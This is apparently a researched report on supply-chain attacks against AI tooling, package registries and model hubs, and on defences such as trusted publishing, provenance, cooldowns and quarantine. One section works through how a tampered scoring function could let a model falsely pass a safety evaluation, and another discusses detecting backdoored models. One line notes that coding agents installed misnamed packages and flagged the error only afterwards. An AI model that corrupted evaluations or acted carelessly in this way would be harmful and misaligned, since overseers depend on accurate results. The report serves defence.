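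Ecosyste.ms' *lm-eval* shows that the build had its own weaknesses in August 2025, when an automated security check gave the project 5.8 out of 10. Maintainers had approved 22 of the last 30 changes before accepting them. None of the 17 outside components in the automated builds had a fixed version, including those in the job that publishes releases. The attack on LiteLLM began with a malicious release of a build tool, so this is a realistic way to attack the project. Only five people had made more than a hundred commits each. depscope's *lm-eval* lists 91 dependencies and about 388,000 weekly downloads for the package, but many of the dependencies are optional, so a basic installation brings in fewer.

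TransformerLens is much smaller, with about 19,000 weekly downloads and 21 direct dependencies, according to depscope's *transformer-lens*. Researchers use it for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Neel Nanda created it and later handed it on. In September 2024, Snyk's *transformer-lens* listed 90 contributors but only one account that could publish on PyPI.

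Its funding has been modest and short-term. In 2025 the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The request, *transformerlens bridge funding*, was for $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have kept the project going for the rest of the year. Meyer later reported on Manifund that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

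Meyer then needed to step back, and a new primary maintainer took over in February 2026. According to the TransformerLens notes on version 3.0, the successor had worked with him on earlier projects and had contributed to the library for several months. This handover was far safer than Tarr's transfer of event-stream to a stranger, but it still relied on the chance that a suitable person happened to be available.

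All three projects depend directly on numpy, the standard Python library for numerical work, and on a small package called typing-extensions. An attacker who hijacked either package could reach all three projects without targeting their maintainers.

That attacker would probably steal credentials before trying anything subtler. Researchers run these tools on machines that hold keys to AI companies' services and sometimes the weights of unreleased models. The most likely serious attack on Inspect would therefore resemble the one on LiteLLM, with secrets stolen rather than test results corrupted.

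### How a changed scoring function would alter a result

Suppose a company will release a model only if it complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The company tests the model on 1,000 such requests. For each answer, a scoring function returns 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused, and the evaluation tool averages the scores. The model complies with 80 of the requests, so the correct result is 8% and the company should not release the model.

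Now suppose an attacker has changed the scoring function to return 0 for some of the answers that deserve a 1. If h is the true rate of compliance and s is the share of compliant answers that the function hides, the tool reports

h × (1 − s).

With h at 8%, any s above 37.5% brings the reported rate below 5%. The attacker needs to change only 31 of the 1,000 scores, which leaves 49 recorded cases of compliance and a reported rate of 4.9%. A line or two of code could do this, and the tool would still run normally and give correct scores in the other 969 cases.

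Someone who reread 20 random answers and checked their scores would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one of the 31 wrong scores. With 100 answers, the chance would be about 96%. But automatic scoring also produces accidental errors, and the reader might dismiss a single wrong score as one of those. The 31 errors all make the model look safer, which shows that they are not accidental.

Rescoring all the saved answers with an older, trusted version of the tool would find the 31 at once, and it would take little compute because nobody would have to run the model again. EleutherAI's harness can save each answer and its score for this purpose. However, the altered package writes those records and could save a refusal in place of the real answer, so a log from the separate server that runs the model would be better evidence.

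The company could also test the scoring function beforehand on answers whose correct scores it knows. That would catch a crude change but miss code that acts only when the model being scored has a particular name, just as the malicious code in event-stream acted only inside the Copay wallet. A second laboratory could repeat the evaluation, but if it installed the same bad release, it would also get about 4.9%, and both teams would take the agreement as confirmation.

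An accidental bug could distort a result in the same way, and bugs probably cause more wrong results than sabotage does. An attacker would need a reason to want one particular model to pass. Companies still have good reason to make these checks, because most of the checks also catch bugs.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic could accept all this and still treat it as a matter for ordinary computer security. The known attackers wanted credentials, cryptocurrency or commissions, and none is publicly known to have tried to make a model more dangerous. For people who want a dangerous model, downloading an open one and training away its refusals is easier than hijacking a maintainer's account. The largest developers also train their own models, so a hijacked Hugging Face account would not alter the most capable systems. The usual precautions would have stopped much of the damage. OpenAI, for example,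 blamed its exposure to the malicious Axios release on its own settings.

The argument from motive holds for past attacks but is of little use in predicting future ones. TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, could not have known what most of its victims' credentials would give access to. Thieves who gain access to an AI developer's systems can sell it to someone with other aims. Amazon attributes the Axios attack to a North Korean group, and a government may want a model for reasons besides money.

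Developers that train their own models still use other people's packages, and so do their suppliers. Malicious releases reached OpenAI and Mercor this way.

Ordinary precautions work, but many people don't take them. PyPI estimates from the number of malicious downloads that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time were fetching whatever version was newest. Even OpenAI was still rolling out its protective settings when the TanStack attack came. Altered weights are a deeper problem because neither a hash nor a signature can show how a model will behave.

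Agents that install software are also making the precautions harder to apply. When coding agents in Bagmar and Saraf's test installed a package under the wrong name, they mostly pointed out the error only afterwards. As developers hand more engineering work to agents, the agents will probably install more packages without anyone checking the name first, including inside AI laboratories.

On the evidence so far, theft is an ordinary security problem, as the sceptic argues, though it calls for more care because AI developers have more to lose. That argument is weaker for altered weights and steered agents, because the usual tools for checking software were not built to judge a model's behaviour or instructions written in plain language.

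Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning models have a supply chain problem that urgently needs solutions. They compare training a model with building a program. Training data corresponds roughly to dependencies, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the program that users install. An attacker can interfere at each stage, and the paper gives examples for several, including leaked Hugging Face tokens and attacks on PyTorch.

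Because preventing every such attack is hard, the proposed defenses focus on detection. Publishers would sign their models and record the signatures in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Users could then check that they had received the same version as everyone else, and publishers could look for signatures they had not made. Developers would also commit cryptographically to their training data, so they could later prove whether it included a particular item.

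Meiklejohn and colleagues also present the opposing view that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast for standard protections, and that any workable protection would cost too much. They answer that signing is cheap and that model hubs can adopt it without waiting for the rest of the software to stop changing. This addresses cost and timing but doesn't show that the problem is more urgent than others, and most of the real attacks they cite involved malware or impersonation, not a model whose behaviour someone had secretly changed.

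Signing also achieves little unless someone checks the signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that users still have to set up the checks themselves.

### Whether openness is the cause

Open registries let strangers publish, which makes it easy to create lookalike packages and fake models. Closed suppliers largely avoid that problem, but they are still vulnerable to stolen credentials and harmful updates. In 2020 attackers put a backdoor into updates of Orion, SolarWinds's closed network-management product, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Insiders are also a danger. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with a model's training.

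Unlike a volunteer, a closed vendor usually has a security team and contracts that make it answerable to its customers. But if someone alters a model that the vendor serves from its own computers, every customer may get the altered version at once, with no earlier copy to return to, whereas people who have already downloaded an open model keep their files. If the original model is faulty, however, a vendor can withdraw it for everybody, while nobody could recall the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

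Open release also lets outsiders inspect a model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post replying to an essay from the security company Semgrep, disputes the idea that open weights add risk because nobody can detect poisoning. It mainly argues that every known way of finding hidden behaviour needs some access to the model. A researcher may compare the weights with an earlier version, try to reconstruct the input that triggers the behaviour, or measure the model's internal activity while it runs. Customers of a closed model usually can't do any of this and have to trust the vendor to do it.

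The post's best evidence comes from detectors that Anthropic tested on backdoored models it had made. Given one prompt that set off the bad behaviour and one that didn't, the detectors scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. That is impressive, but the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for, and an attacker would try to hide it. Rare triggers also make false alarms a serious problem. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a detector that caught every trigger but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught.

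The right to inspect something does not mean that anyone will. XZ Utils was open source, and its backdoor still reached users. But because the code was open, Andres Freund could trace the slow logins he had noticed to their cause without asking a vendor for permission. Outsiders could likewise compare two versions of Inspect's scoring code line by line, which they could not do with a company's private evaluation tool.

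## Controls on who can publish

A registry can decide what a person must present before it accepts a new release, though it can't secure a volunteer's laptop. For years, a password or a stored token was enough. The largest package registries have since added two-factor login, phishing-resistant keys, trusted publishing and provenance attestations, each of which makes some kinds of theft less useful to an attacker.

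### Two-factor login

A user with two-factor login enters a password and then proves they have a second item, most often a phone with a code app. During setup, the registry and the phone store the same secret. Both later calculate a short code from that secret and the current time, and the registry accepts the login if the codes match. An attacker with a password leaked from another site still needs a current code, or a stolen session or token that the registry accepts without one. This would have mattered in 2018, because the eslint-scope maintainer had reused a password and had no second factor.

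PyPI has required two-factor login for every account since 1 January 2024. npm began requiring it in 2022, first for maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents, then for those of the top 500, then for those of packages with over a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. Of the 25 registries compared in *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), only PyPI and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, require it for all users.

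Automated builds can't enter a two-factor code, so registries let them publish with a stored token instead. Anyone who steals the token can also publish without a code. Zimmermann and colleagues warned of this in 2019. The malicious LiteLLM releases reached PyPI through a stolen token more than two years after PyPI began requiring two-factor authentication.

GitHub, which owns npm, began restricting tokens after the first Shai-Hulud worm. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed a seven-day limit on tokens, but the limit that took effect that October was 90 days, according to heise online's *After major attack*. On 9 December npm revoked all its older "classic" tokens and cut logins from a maintainer's own computer to two-hour sessions, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). It also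 began enabling two-factor publishing by default for new packages, but did not change existing ones.

Some npm tokens can still bypass two-factor authentication. Since July 2026 they can't add maintainers or create more tokens, and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for stopping them from publishing directly. Expiry dates help with tokens forgotten in old build logs but do little against a worm, which can use a token within minutes of finding it.

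### Phishing-resistant keys

With a security key, users don't type a login code that a fake site could pass on to PyPI. The key can be a small USB device or a passkey stored on a phone or computer. When a user registers one with PyPI, the device creates a pair of keys tied to the address pypi.org. It keeps the private key, and PyPI stores the public one. At login, PyPI sends a random challenge, and the device signs it only if the browser is at that address.

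In July 2025 attackers sent PyPI users to pypj.org, which forwarded everything to the real site and could capture passwords, codes and sessions. PyPI found that the owners of four accounts had been tricked. The attackers used one of the accounts to publish two malicious versions of num2words, a package that writes numbers out as words. A security key would not have signed a login for pypj.org, even if the user believed the site was real.

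By the end of 2025, more than 52% of PyPI's active users had a phishing-resistant login method, according to PyPI (2025). PyPI now asks users who still rely on phone codes to confirm by email when they log in from an unfamiliar device. npm no longer lets users set up phone codes, though existing ones still work.

An attacker who can't phish the login must get the device itself, run malware on a computer that is already logged in, or convince the registry that the owner has lost the key. In June 2026, npm made the last of these harder by blocking high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after their email address is changed or a recovery code is used (GitHub, 2026). The delay gives the real owner time to object.

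### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored token from the build service. It works as follows:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which source repository may publish the package, and which workflow file (the script for an automated build) in that repository.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed identity token that names the repository and the file.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares those names with the maintainer's settings.
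4. If they match, the registry accepts the release. The credential soon expires, so a copy of it is worthless later.

The attacker must now get code into that workflow, either by gaining write access to the repository or by exploiting a mistake in how the workflow runs.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. By the end of 2025, over 50,000 PyPI projects used it, roughly 7% of the total. These projects accounted for more than 20% of uploaded files.

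A project can set up trusted publishing and still accept tokens. In December 2024, attackers published two malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package on PyPI, through the project's own publishing workflow. They later uploaded two more with an old token that nobody had revoked.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026, covering 41 malicious releases, to test what refusing token uploads would have achieved. Refusing these uploads would have blocked all 20 releases for which the attacker held only a token, but none of the other 21, because those attackers controlled the maintainer's account and could publish as the maintainer.

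npm has also offered staged publishing since May 2026. A build uploads a release to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing, so that controlling the build is no longer enough. Since September, trusted publishing on npm has allowed only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

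### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. The build service records the file's hash along with the source repository, commit, workflow and branch. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and ties the signature to that workflow. The signature then goes into a public log. On PyPI and npm, a project that uses trusted publishing in the standard way gets attestations without extra work.

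An attestation makes an attack harder only if somebody checks it, because otherwise the attacker can leave it out. If a user's installer accepts a package only with an attestation from the project's own repository, a stolen npm login is not enough to get a malicious package installed, because the attacker can't make the build service sign a false repository name.

Attestations are fairly common on active packages and rare elsewhere. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found them on the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found them on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but both samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, which leaves out most of npm.

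Few tools check for attestations by default. pnpm, an alternative to the npm client, has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this setting would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It could not have flagged releases of packages that had never had attestations. Attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 through by adding their own evidence, because pnpm doesn't check which repository the evidence refers to.

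The setting also blocked legitimate releases. It prevented installation of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of those failed because a maintainer of semver, a package for comparing version numbers, had published a security fix for an older version by hand, without an attestation. A volunteer's manual release can look the same as one published by someone using stolen credentials.

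### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Several attacks in 2026 used a project's own build process, so the malicious packages carried correct attestations. In May, attackers published 84 malicious package files from TanStack, the collection of JavaScript libraries through which a worm reached OpenAI. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, describes how they did it. They proposed a change from their own copy of the repository, and a badly configured workflow ran their code. That code altered cached files that the release workflow later reused. When the release workflow ran, code in the altered files read its identity token from memory and used it to publish.

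SLSA grades build services by how well they protect the record. Level 2, which npm's standard provenance meets, requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing credentials. A level 3 service would have stopped this attack. GitHub has since prevented less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache.

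Attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages on 1 June without changing the project's protected main branch. They used a maintainer's GitHub account, which had write access, to create temporary branches containing a workflow file with the name npm expected. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that npm checks the file's name but not its branch, unless the maintainer has set up an optional GitHub environment that restricts which branches can publish. The attestations accurately recorded the temporary branches, but the publishing process did not reject them.

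The workflow for OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications, published a package whenever anyone wrote "npm publish" under a proposed change, without checking who had written the comment. On 28 August a stranger proposed changes and posted the comment, which published them without a password or stored token. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, counts ten malicious versions. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

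*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the security company CloudSEK's findings on a campaign that reached an MCP server. On 9 September, someone with access to the maintainer's account changed the release workflow of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp so that it would publish without a person's involvement. The malicious version was the latest one on npm for almost 36 minutes. Its malware, GHAPPIER, ran when an agent started the server, not during installation, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation.

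A valid attestation supports the claim that a file with a given hash came from a given build of a given commit. The file is harmless only if the commit and everything else that entered the build are free of malicious code. The attestations were accurate in both the GHAPPIER attack, where the malicious code was in the commit, and the TanStack attack, where it came from the cache.

An independent rebuild from the same source could expose the TanStack attack, because a clean cache would produce a file different from the published one. A rebuild would not expose the GHAPPIER malware because it would reproduce it exactly. Rebuilding is also unreliable as a routine test. Of the rebuilds that Solarin and colleagues completed, 53% to 87% matched the published package, depending on the registry, and most mismatches had harmless causes, such as a different version of a build tool.

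### The controls against the record

The table below shows how each control would have affected the attacks if it had been fully in force. "Stopped" means the attacker's method would have failed, "hindered" means it would have taken more work or given the attacker less time, and "not affected" means it would have worked as it did. The entries are judgements based on published accounts of the attacks.

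| Incident and way in | One-time codes | Security keys | Trusted publishing, with tokens refused | Installer requires provenance from the project's repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope, 2018: reused password | Stopped | Stopped | Not affected | Stopped |
| ctx, 2022: expired email domain | Stopped | Stopped | Not affected | Stopped |
| XZ Utils, 2024: malicious co-maintainer | Not affected | Not affected | Hindered | Hindered |
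| num2words, chalk and debug, 2025: phished login | Hindered | Stopped | Not affected | Stopped |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025: stolen tokens | Not affected | Not affected | Stopped | Stopped |
| postmark-mcp, 2025: malicious publisher | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| LiteLLM, 2026: stolen token | Not affected | Not affected | Stopped | Stopped |
| Axios, 2026: malware on maintainer's computer | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Stopped |
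| TanStack, 2026: flawed workflow | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Red Hat, 2026: access to GitHub account | Probably not affected | Probably not affected | Not affected | Stopped only if the installer also checks the branch |
| keyv (ChainDrop), 2026: access to GitHub account | Unknown | Unknown | Not affected | Not affected |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, 2026: flawed workflow | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
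| GHAPPIER, 2026: access to GitHub account | Probably not affected | Probably not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

The last column is based on the most generous assumptions: that the project attested every release and that users insisted on attestation. Neither was true of chalk or LiteLLM at the time of the attacks. Some attackers also had other access. TeamPCP, for example, controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and might have used it to start a release build if the stolen token had failed. XZ Utils is marked "hindered" because the script that activated its backdoor was missing from the public repository. Jia Tan would have had to add it there, where others might have noticed it.

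Every attack in the table since May 2026 went through the project's own build, but the table doesn't measure how common such attacks are. Attackers published 119 of the 4,229 malicious npm versions in Santos-Grueiro's census through the project's own trusted publisher. That share may grow as more projects stop using publishing tokens. BoostSecurity quotes a researcher who complains that trusted publishing merely gives GitHub tokens the role npm tokens had.

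Staged publishing would probably have stopped the automated releases from TanStack, Red Hat and OpenAPI React Query Codegen, because maintainers would have had no reason to approve releases they hadn't started. The GHAPPIER attacker, who had access to a maintainer's account, would also have needed the second factor. The GHAPPIER attack came six days after npm announced that staging was the default, so the project evidently still allowed direct publishing.

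### Effects and costs

Nobody appears to have estimated how many takeovers these controls prevented. GitHub's summary of its 2026 changes gives no figures for attacks before and after them. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading anyway, because the largest npm worms came after the two-factor mandates, when attackers were putting far more effort into package registries. A fairer test would compare takeovers of npm packages with slightly more than 500 dependents, whose maintainers had to use two-factor authentication, with takeovers of packages that had slightly fewer. Takeovers are rare, however, so the result might be very uncertain.

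The drawbacks are easier to see, and many of them fall on volunteers. ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet* (2025) warns publishers who work from their own computers that they will have to log in again every two hours. OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* adds that the new limits may break release processes, including ones that follow GitHub's earlier instructions. Trusted publishing works only from supported build services, so people who publish from a laptop have to learn to run one. A badly written workflow can also be more dangerous than publishing from a laptop.

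Protecting accounts also creates work for registries. PyPI resolved 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025, though it doesn't say how many came from people who had lost a second factor. When users reported the pypj.org emails on a Saturday, volunteer administrators did much of the early work. One had to leave partway through the evening for personal reasons, and the full response began on Monday.

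### What model hubs and agent tool registries have adopted

Hugging Face offers two-factor login but does not appear to require it of everyone who can upload a model. Requiring it of everyone would still leave a gap, because people usually upload through Git or a program, using a token or an SSH key instead of logging in. Hugging Face also marks some organisations as verified, which helps users distinguish a company's own account from an impostor such as Open-OSS. However, a thief who takes over a verified account also gets the mark, and organisation verification does not cover the many popular models in personal accounts.

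Tools for signing models have developed faster than publishers have adopted them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The program calculates a hash of every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore. Users can recalculate the hashes to detect any file that has changed since signing. If users knew whose signature to expect, this check would reveal that weights had been replaced by a thief who had only a Hugging Face token.

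Build provenance is harder to apply to models. Training may take weeks on private machines, and repeating it rarely produces exactly the same weights. Conversion is much easier to check, because a converter such as lmstudio-community can use a standard tool that needs little computing power and usually gives the same output each time. A public build service could do the conversion and attest to the original commit and the tool version. Anyone could then repeat the conversion to check the result.

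The official MCP registry already accepts short-lived credentials from GitHub builds, as well as GitHub logins and keys tied to a domain. Most of its entries point to packages on registries such as npm and PyPI, so the controls on those package registries also protect the MCP servers they host. The GHAPPIER attack demonstrated that the same limits apply. These controls don't protect users of remote servers.

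Skills that users install straight from GitHub depend on the security of the author's GitHub account. GitHub requires two-factor login for contributors it selects, and 95% of those it approached in 2023 had enrolled by April 2024. Registries that host skills themselves tend to have weaker controls. Typically, a single token that never expires covers everything its owner publishes and sits unencrypted on the owner's computer. Any program the owner runs, including another skill, could read the token and publish in the owner's name.

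The easiest improvement for Hugging Face would be to follow npm and require security keys for accounts whose models pass a download threshold. The company already has the download counts, and the rule would cover owners like Bingsu, whose models millions of people use, without applying to every student who uploads an experiment. Skill registries could issue tokens that expire and work for only one skill, as package registries have done for years with packages.

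npm and PyPI could let maintainers name the branch that may publish, and warn them if any branch can. Santos-Grueiro proposes that registries also publish how each release was authenticated. They already know whether a person logged in or a program used a token, and that information would help users tell a volunteer's handmade security fix from a release published with a stolen token. Isolated builds and attested training would take much more work. Even then, a maintainer with malicious intentions could pass every one of these checks.

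## Checks and delays before installation

No check on publishers stops every malicious release, so users and registries also need defences that work after one is published. Users can keep their current versions, delay installing new ones and block packages from running code during installation. Registries can withdraw a release when someone reports it, or have a person review it first.

### Pinning versions and contents

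Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version. A lock file does this for the whole dependency tree, and a good one also records a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file's contents. The installer recalculates the hash after each download and stops if it differs. A malicious new release can't reach the project until somebody updates the lock file. The command `pip freeze` lists versions without hashes, so PyPI warns developers not to treat its output as a lock file.

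Pinning hashes as well as version numbers matters because one PyPI release can contain several files. Someone with a stolen token used to be able to add a malicious file to a years-old release, and pip might have picked that file for people who had pinned only the version number. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*. Discussion of the rule restarted after the attack on LiteLLM.

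Pinning only a project's direct dependencies is much less effective. *Pinning Is Futile* simulated this in npm and found that it made outdated and vulnerable dependencies more work to maintain. In larger dependency graphs it even increased exposure to malicious updates, which the researchers attributed to how npm resolves versions. They also explored coordinated pinning across many packages, which would require changes to npm.

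### The arithmetic of LiteLLM

The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. The first report reached PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package about 1 hour 12 minutes later. In that time, PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

LiteLLM normally has 15–20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes that makes

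1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000

expected installs, and 119,000 is 46% of them. With 15 million installs a week the share would be 53%, and with 20 million it would be 39%. The attack fell in European working hours on a Tuesday, when installs probably run above the weekly average, so the true share may be towards the lower end. The other installs presumably came from projects that had pinned an older version. Many of the 119,000 were automated builds, and some machines may have downloaded both bad versions, so the number of victims is smaller.

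Assuming an even rate of about 780 bad downloads a minute, some 62,000 had already happened when the first report arrived. Even if PyPI had blocked the package then, it would have prevented slightly under half of the total.

A waiting period makes the installer ignore versions published too recently and take the newest one that is old enough. With a three-day period, pip would have skipped both malicious versions for the whole attack and installed the previous release. Bad downloads would have been close to zero if every user had set a waiting period, and about 60,000 if half had. Users who waited three days would not have been exposed even if detection had taken 28 times as long.

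### Reports and quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators mainly responded to malware by deleting the whole project. Deletion is very hard to reverse, so an administrator had to be sure before acting. Quarantine hides a project from installers and stops its owner from changing it, but an administrator can restore it. It is stronger than "yanking", an older feature that still lets people install a withdrawn release. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December of that year and cleared only one, whose owner had broken the rules by obscuring the code.

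In that first design, quarantine covers the whole project. This suits a new package that contains only malware. But when an attacker hijacks an established package, quarantine also blocks the clean older versions, and users' builds may fail until an administrator lifts the quarantine.

PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time and planned to automate quarantines. Under one proposal, a project would be quarantined after reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. A version of this was working by March 2026, when the attackers behind the LiteLLM releases also hit telnyx, a phone and messaging company's Python library.

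| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| Who quarantined it | An administrator | The automatic system |

The automatic quarantine was slower, probably because the system had to wait for enough credible reports, though PyPI doesn't explain the delay. LiteLLM is extremely popular and drew 13 reports from users. Automation removes the wait for an administrator, which should help most at night and on holidays, but it can't make users report a problem sooner.

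In 2025 PyPI handled 66% of its more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest report took four days (PyPI's review of the year). These times count from the report, which can come long after the upload. Even a prompt quarantine leaves copies on users' machines and on mirrors, which are independent copies of the registry. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found malicious packages on mirrors in several countries and noted that some mirroring tools don't copy deletions.

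### How long to wait

Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of past attacks gives the best data on how long a waiting period needs to be. The 41 malicious releases it covers stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up longer than two and a half days. The study's much larger census of malicious npm versions records when a public advisory appeared for each.

| Waiting period | Missed, of 41 reconstructed releases | Share of 4,229 versions with no advisory yet |
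|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 | 24% |
| Three days | 1 | Between 17% and 24% |
| Seven days | 1 | 17% |
| 30 days | 1 | 10% |

Among the reconstructed releases, a three-day wait keeps out four of the five that a one-day wait misses. Longer waits add nothing, and the one release they still miss has no known removal time. In the census, extending the wait from seven days to thirty gains about as much as extending it from one day to seven, but users have to wait another 23 days. The census understates the benefit of waiting because npm often removes a version before anyone writes the advisory. The smaller reconstructed set may overstate it, since well-documented attacks tend to be on packages that many people watch.

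New malicious packages that nobody watches can go undetected for far longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages published up to 2019 had been available for a median of 67 days before they were publicly reported. Detection has improved greatly since then, with exceptions. In November 2024 researchers found a PyPI package that had been stealing Amazon cloud credentials since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads (*CHASE*, 2026). No practical waiting period would have stopped that package or the XZ Utils backdoor, which went undetected for weeks.

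A very short delay may fail even against a typical hijack. The code editor Visual Studio Code waits two hours before it updates extensions automatically (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). An attack that lasted as long as the one on LiteLLM, two hours and 32 minutes, would still reach users in its last 32 minutes. The editor also skips the delay for trusted publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI, whose accounts would be most valuable to a thief.

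### Someone has to go first

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install a release depend on others to install it first and discover the attack. If everyone waited three days, victims would just notice the attack three days later.

Security companies also find malware, not just victims, which weakens Paterson's objection. They download and inspect new releases during the waiting period, whether or not anyone else installs them, and they flagged the ChainDrop worm within minutes. The LiteLLM case supports Paterson in part, since some of the 13 reports may have come from people who had installed it. The objection is strongest for attacks that scanners miss and users discover by accident, such as the one on event-stream. If everyone waited, those attacks would mostly just happen later, leaving users neither safer nor worse off.

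A registry could also apply the delay to everyone, so that no group of users tests new releases for the rest. The community server gem.coop offers an index of Ruby packages that holds back every new release for 48 hours.

### Security fixes that have to wait

Another critic, insanitybit (2025), points out in *On dependency cooldowns* that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches, which people often need sooner. Tools can avoid much of this problem. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, lets security updates through immediately. Renovate, a similar tool, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, also lift the delay when somebody publishes an advisory against the version a project would otherwise keep (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). An attacker therefore can't avoid the delay just by calling a release a security fix, but a real fix released before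 any advisory still has to wait.

npm is less helpful. Its npm 12 changelog lists a warning for when the waiting period blocks a security fix, and the developer then has to make an exception. In pip and uv, too, a developer can override the delay for one installation. A team that sets a waiting period in these tools needs some way of hearing about urgent flaws.

Delaying new releases by a week seems to disrupt everyday work only a little. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company server that withholds npm and PyPI releases for seven days. The server refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day, and those Jurković looked at were normal releases of common tools. The security company Semgrep also introduced a one-week wait and let developers make their own exceptions. Its *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports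 very little friction, though Semgrep sells tools for this kind of work.

### Blocking install scripts

In 2021, Zahan and colleagues found install scripts in 93.9% of 3,635 malicious npm packages. npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' scripts unless the project allows them. By default, it also refuses dependencies fetched from Git or other web addresses. GitHub had announced this a month earlier in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Packages that compile a component for the user's machine still need their scripts, so developers have to approve those one by one.

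The change won't stop 93.9% of malware, because attackers used install scripts when that was the easiest method and can switch to others. The npm package indexed-btree, which imitated the data-structure library sorted-btree, had no install script and ran its malicious code when a program added an item to the structure. It appeared on 18 June 2026 and had millions of downloads before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The article presents this as a response to npm's new rule, and the timing fits, since GitHub had announced the rule nine days earlier. But the method predates the rule, as the event-stream attack was hidden in ordinary code in 2018.

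Blocking install scripts protects machines that install a package but never run it, and it slows worms that depend on running as soon as they are installed. It would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions, which did not need an install script.

### What users get by default

Most of these protections help only people who turn them on. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. In the ten months after GitHub introduced an optional waiting period, 135 of them (9%) adopted it, and most chose seven days. Many did so only after a checking tool warned them that the setting was missing.

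In the summer of 2026, Dependabot made a three-day delay the default for everyone, which will have covered far more projects than the optional setting did. The delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who types an install command gets whatever version the package manager allows.

| | Waiting period | Code run during installation | Lock file with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
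| npm 12 | Available, off by default | Blocked unless allowed | Yes |
| pnpm 11 and later | One day, with exceptions | Blocked unless allowed | Yes |
| pip 26.1 | Available, off by default | Build code runs if there is no prebuilt file | Experimental |
| uv | Available, off by default | Build code runs if there is no prebuilt file | Yes |

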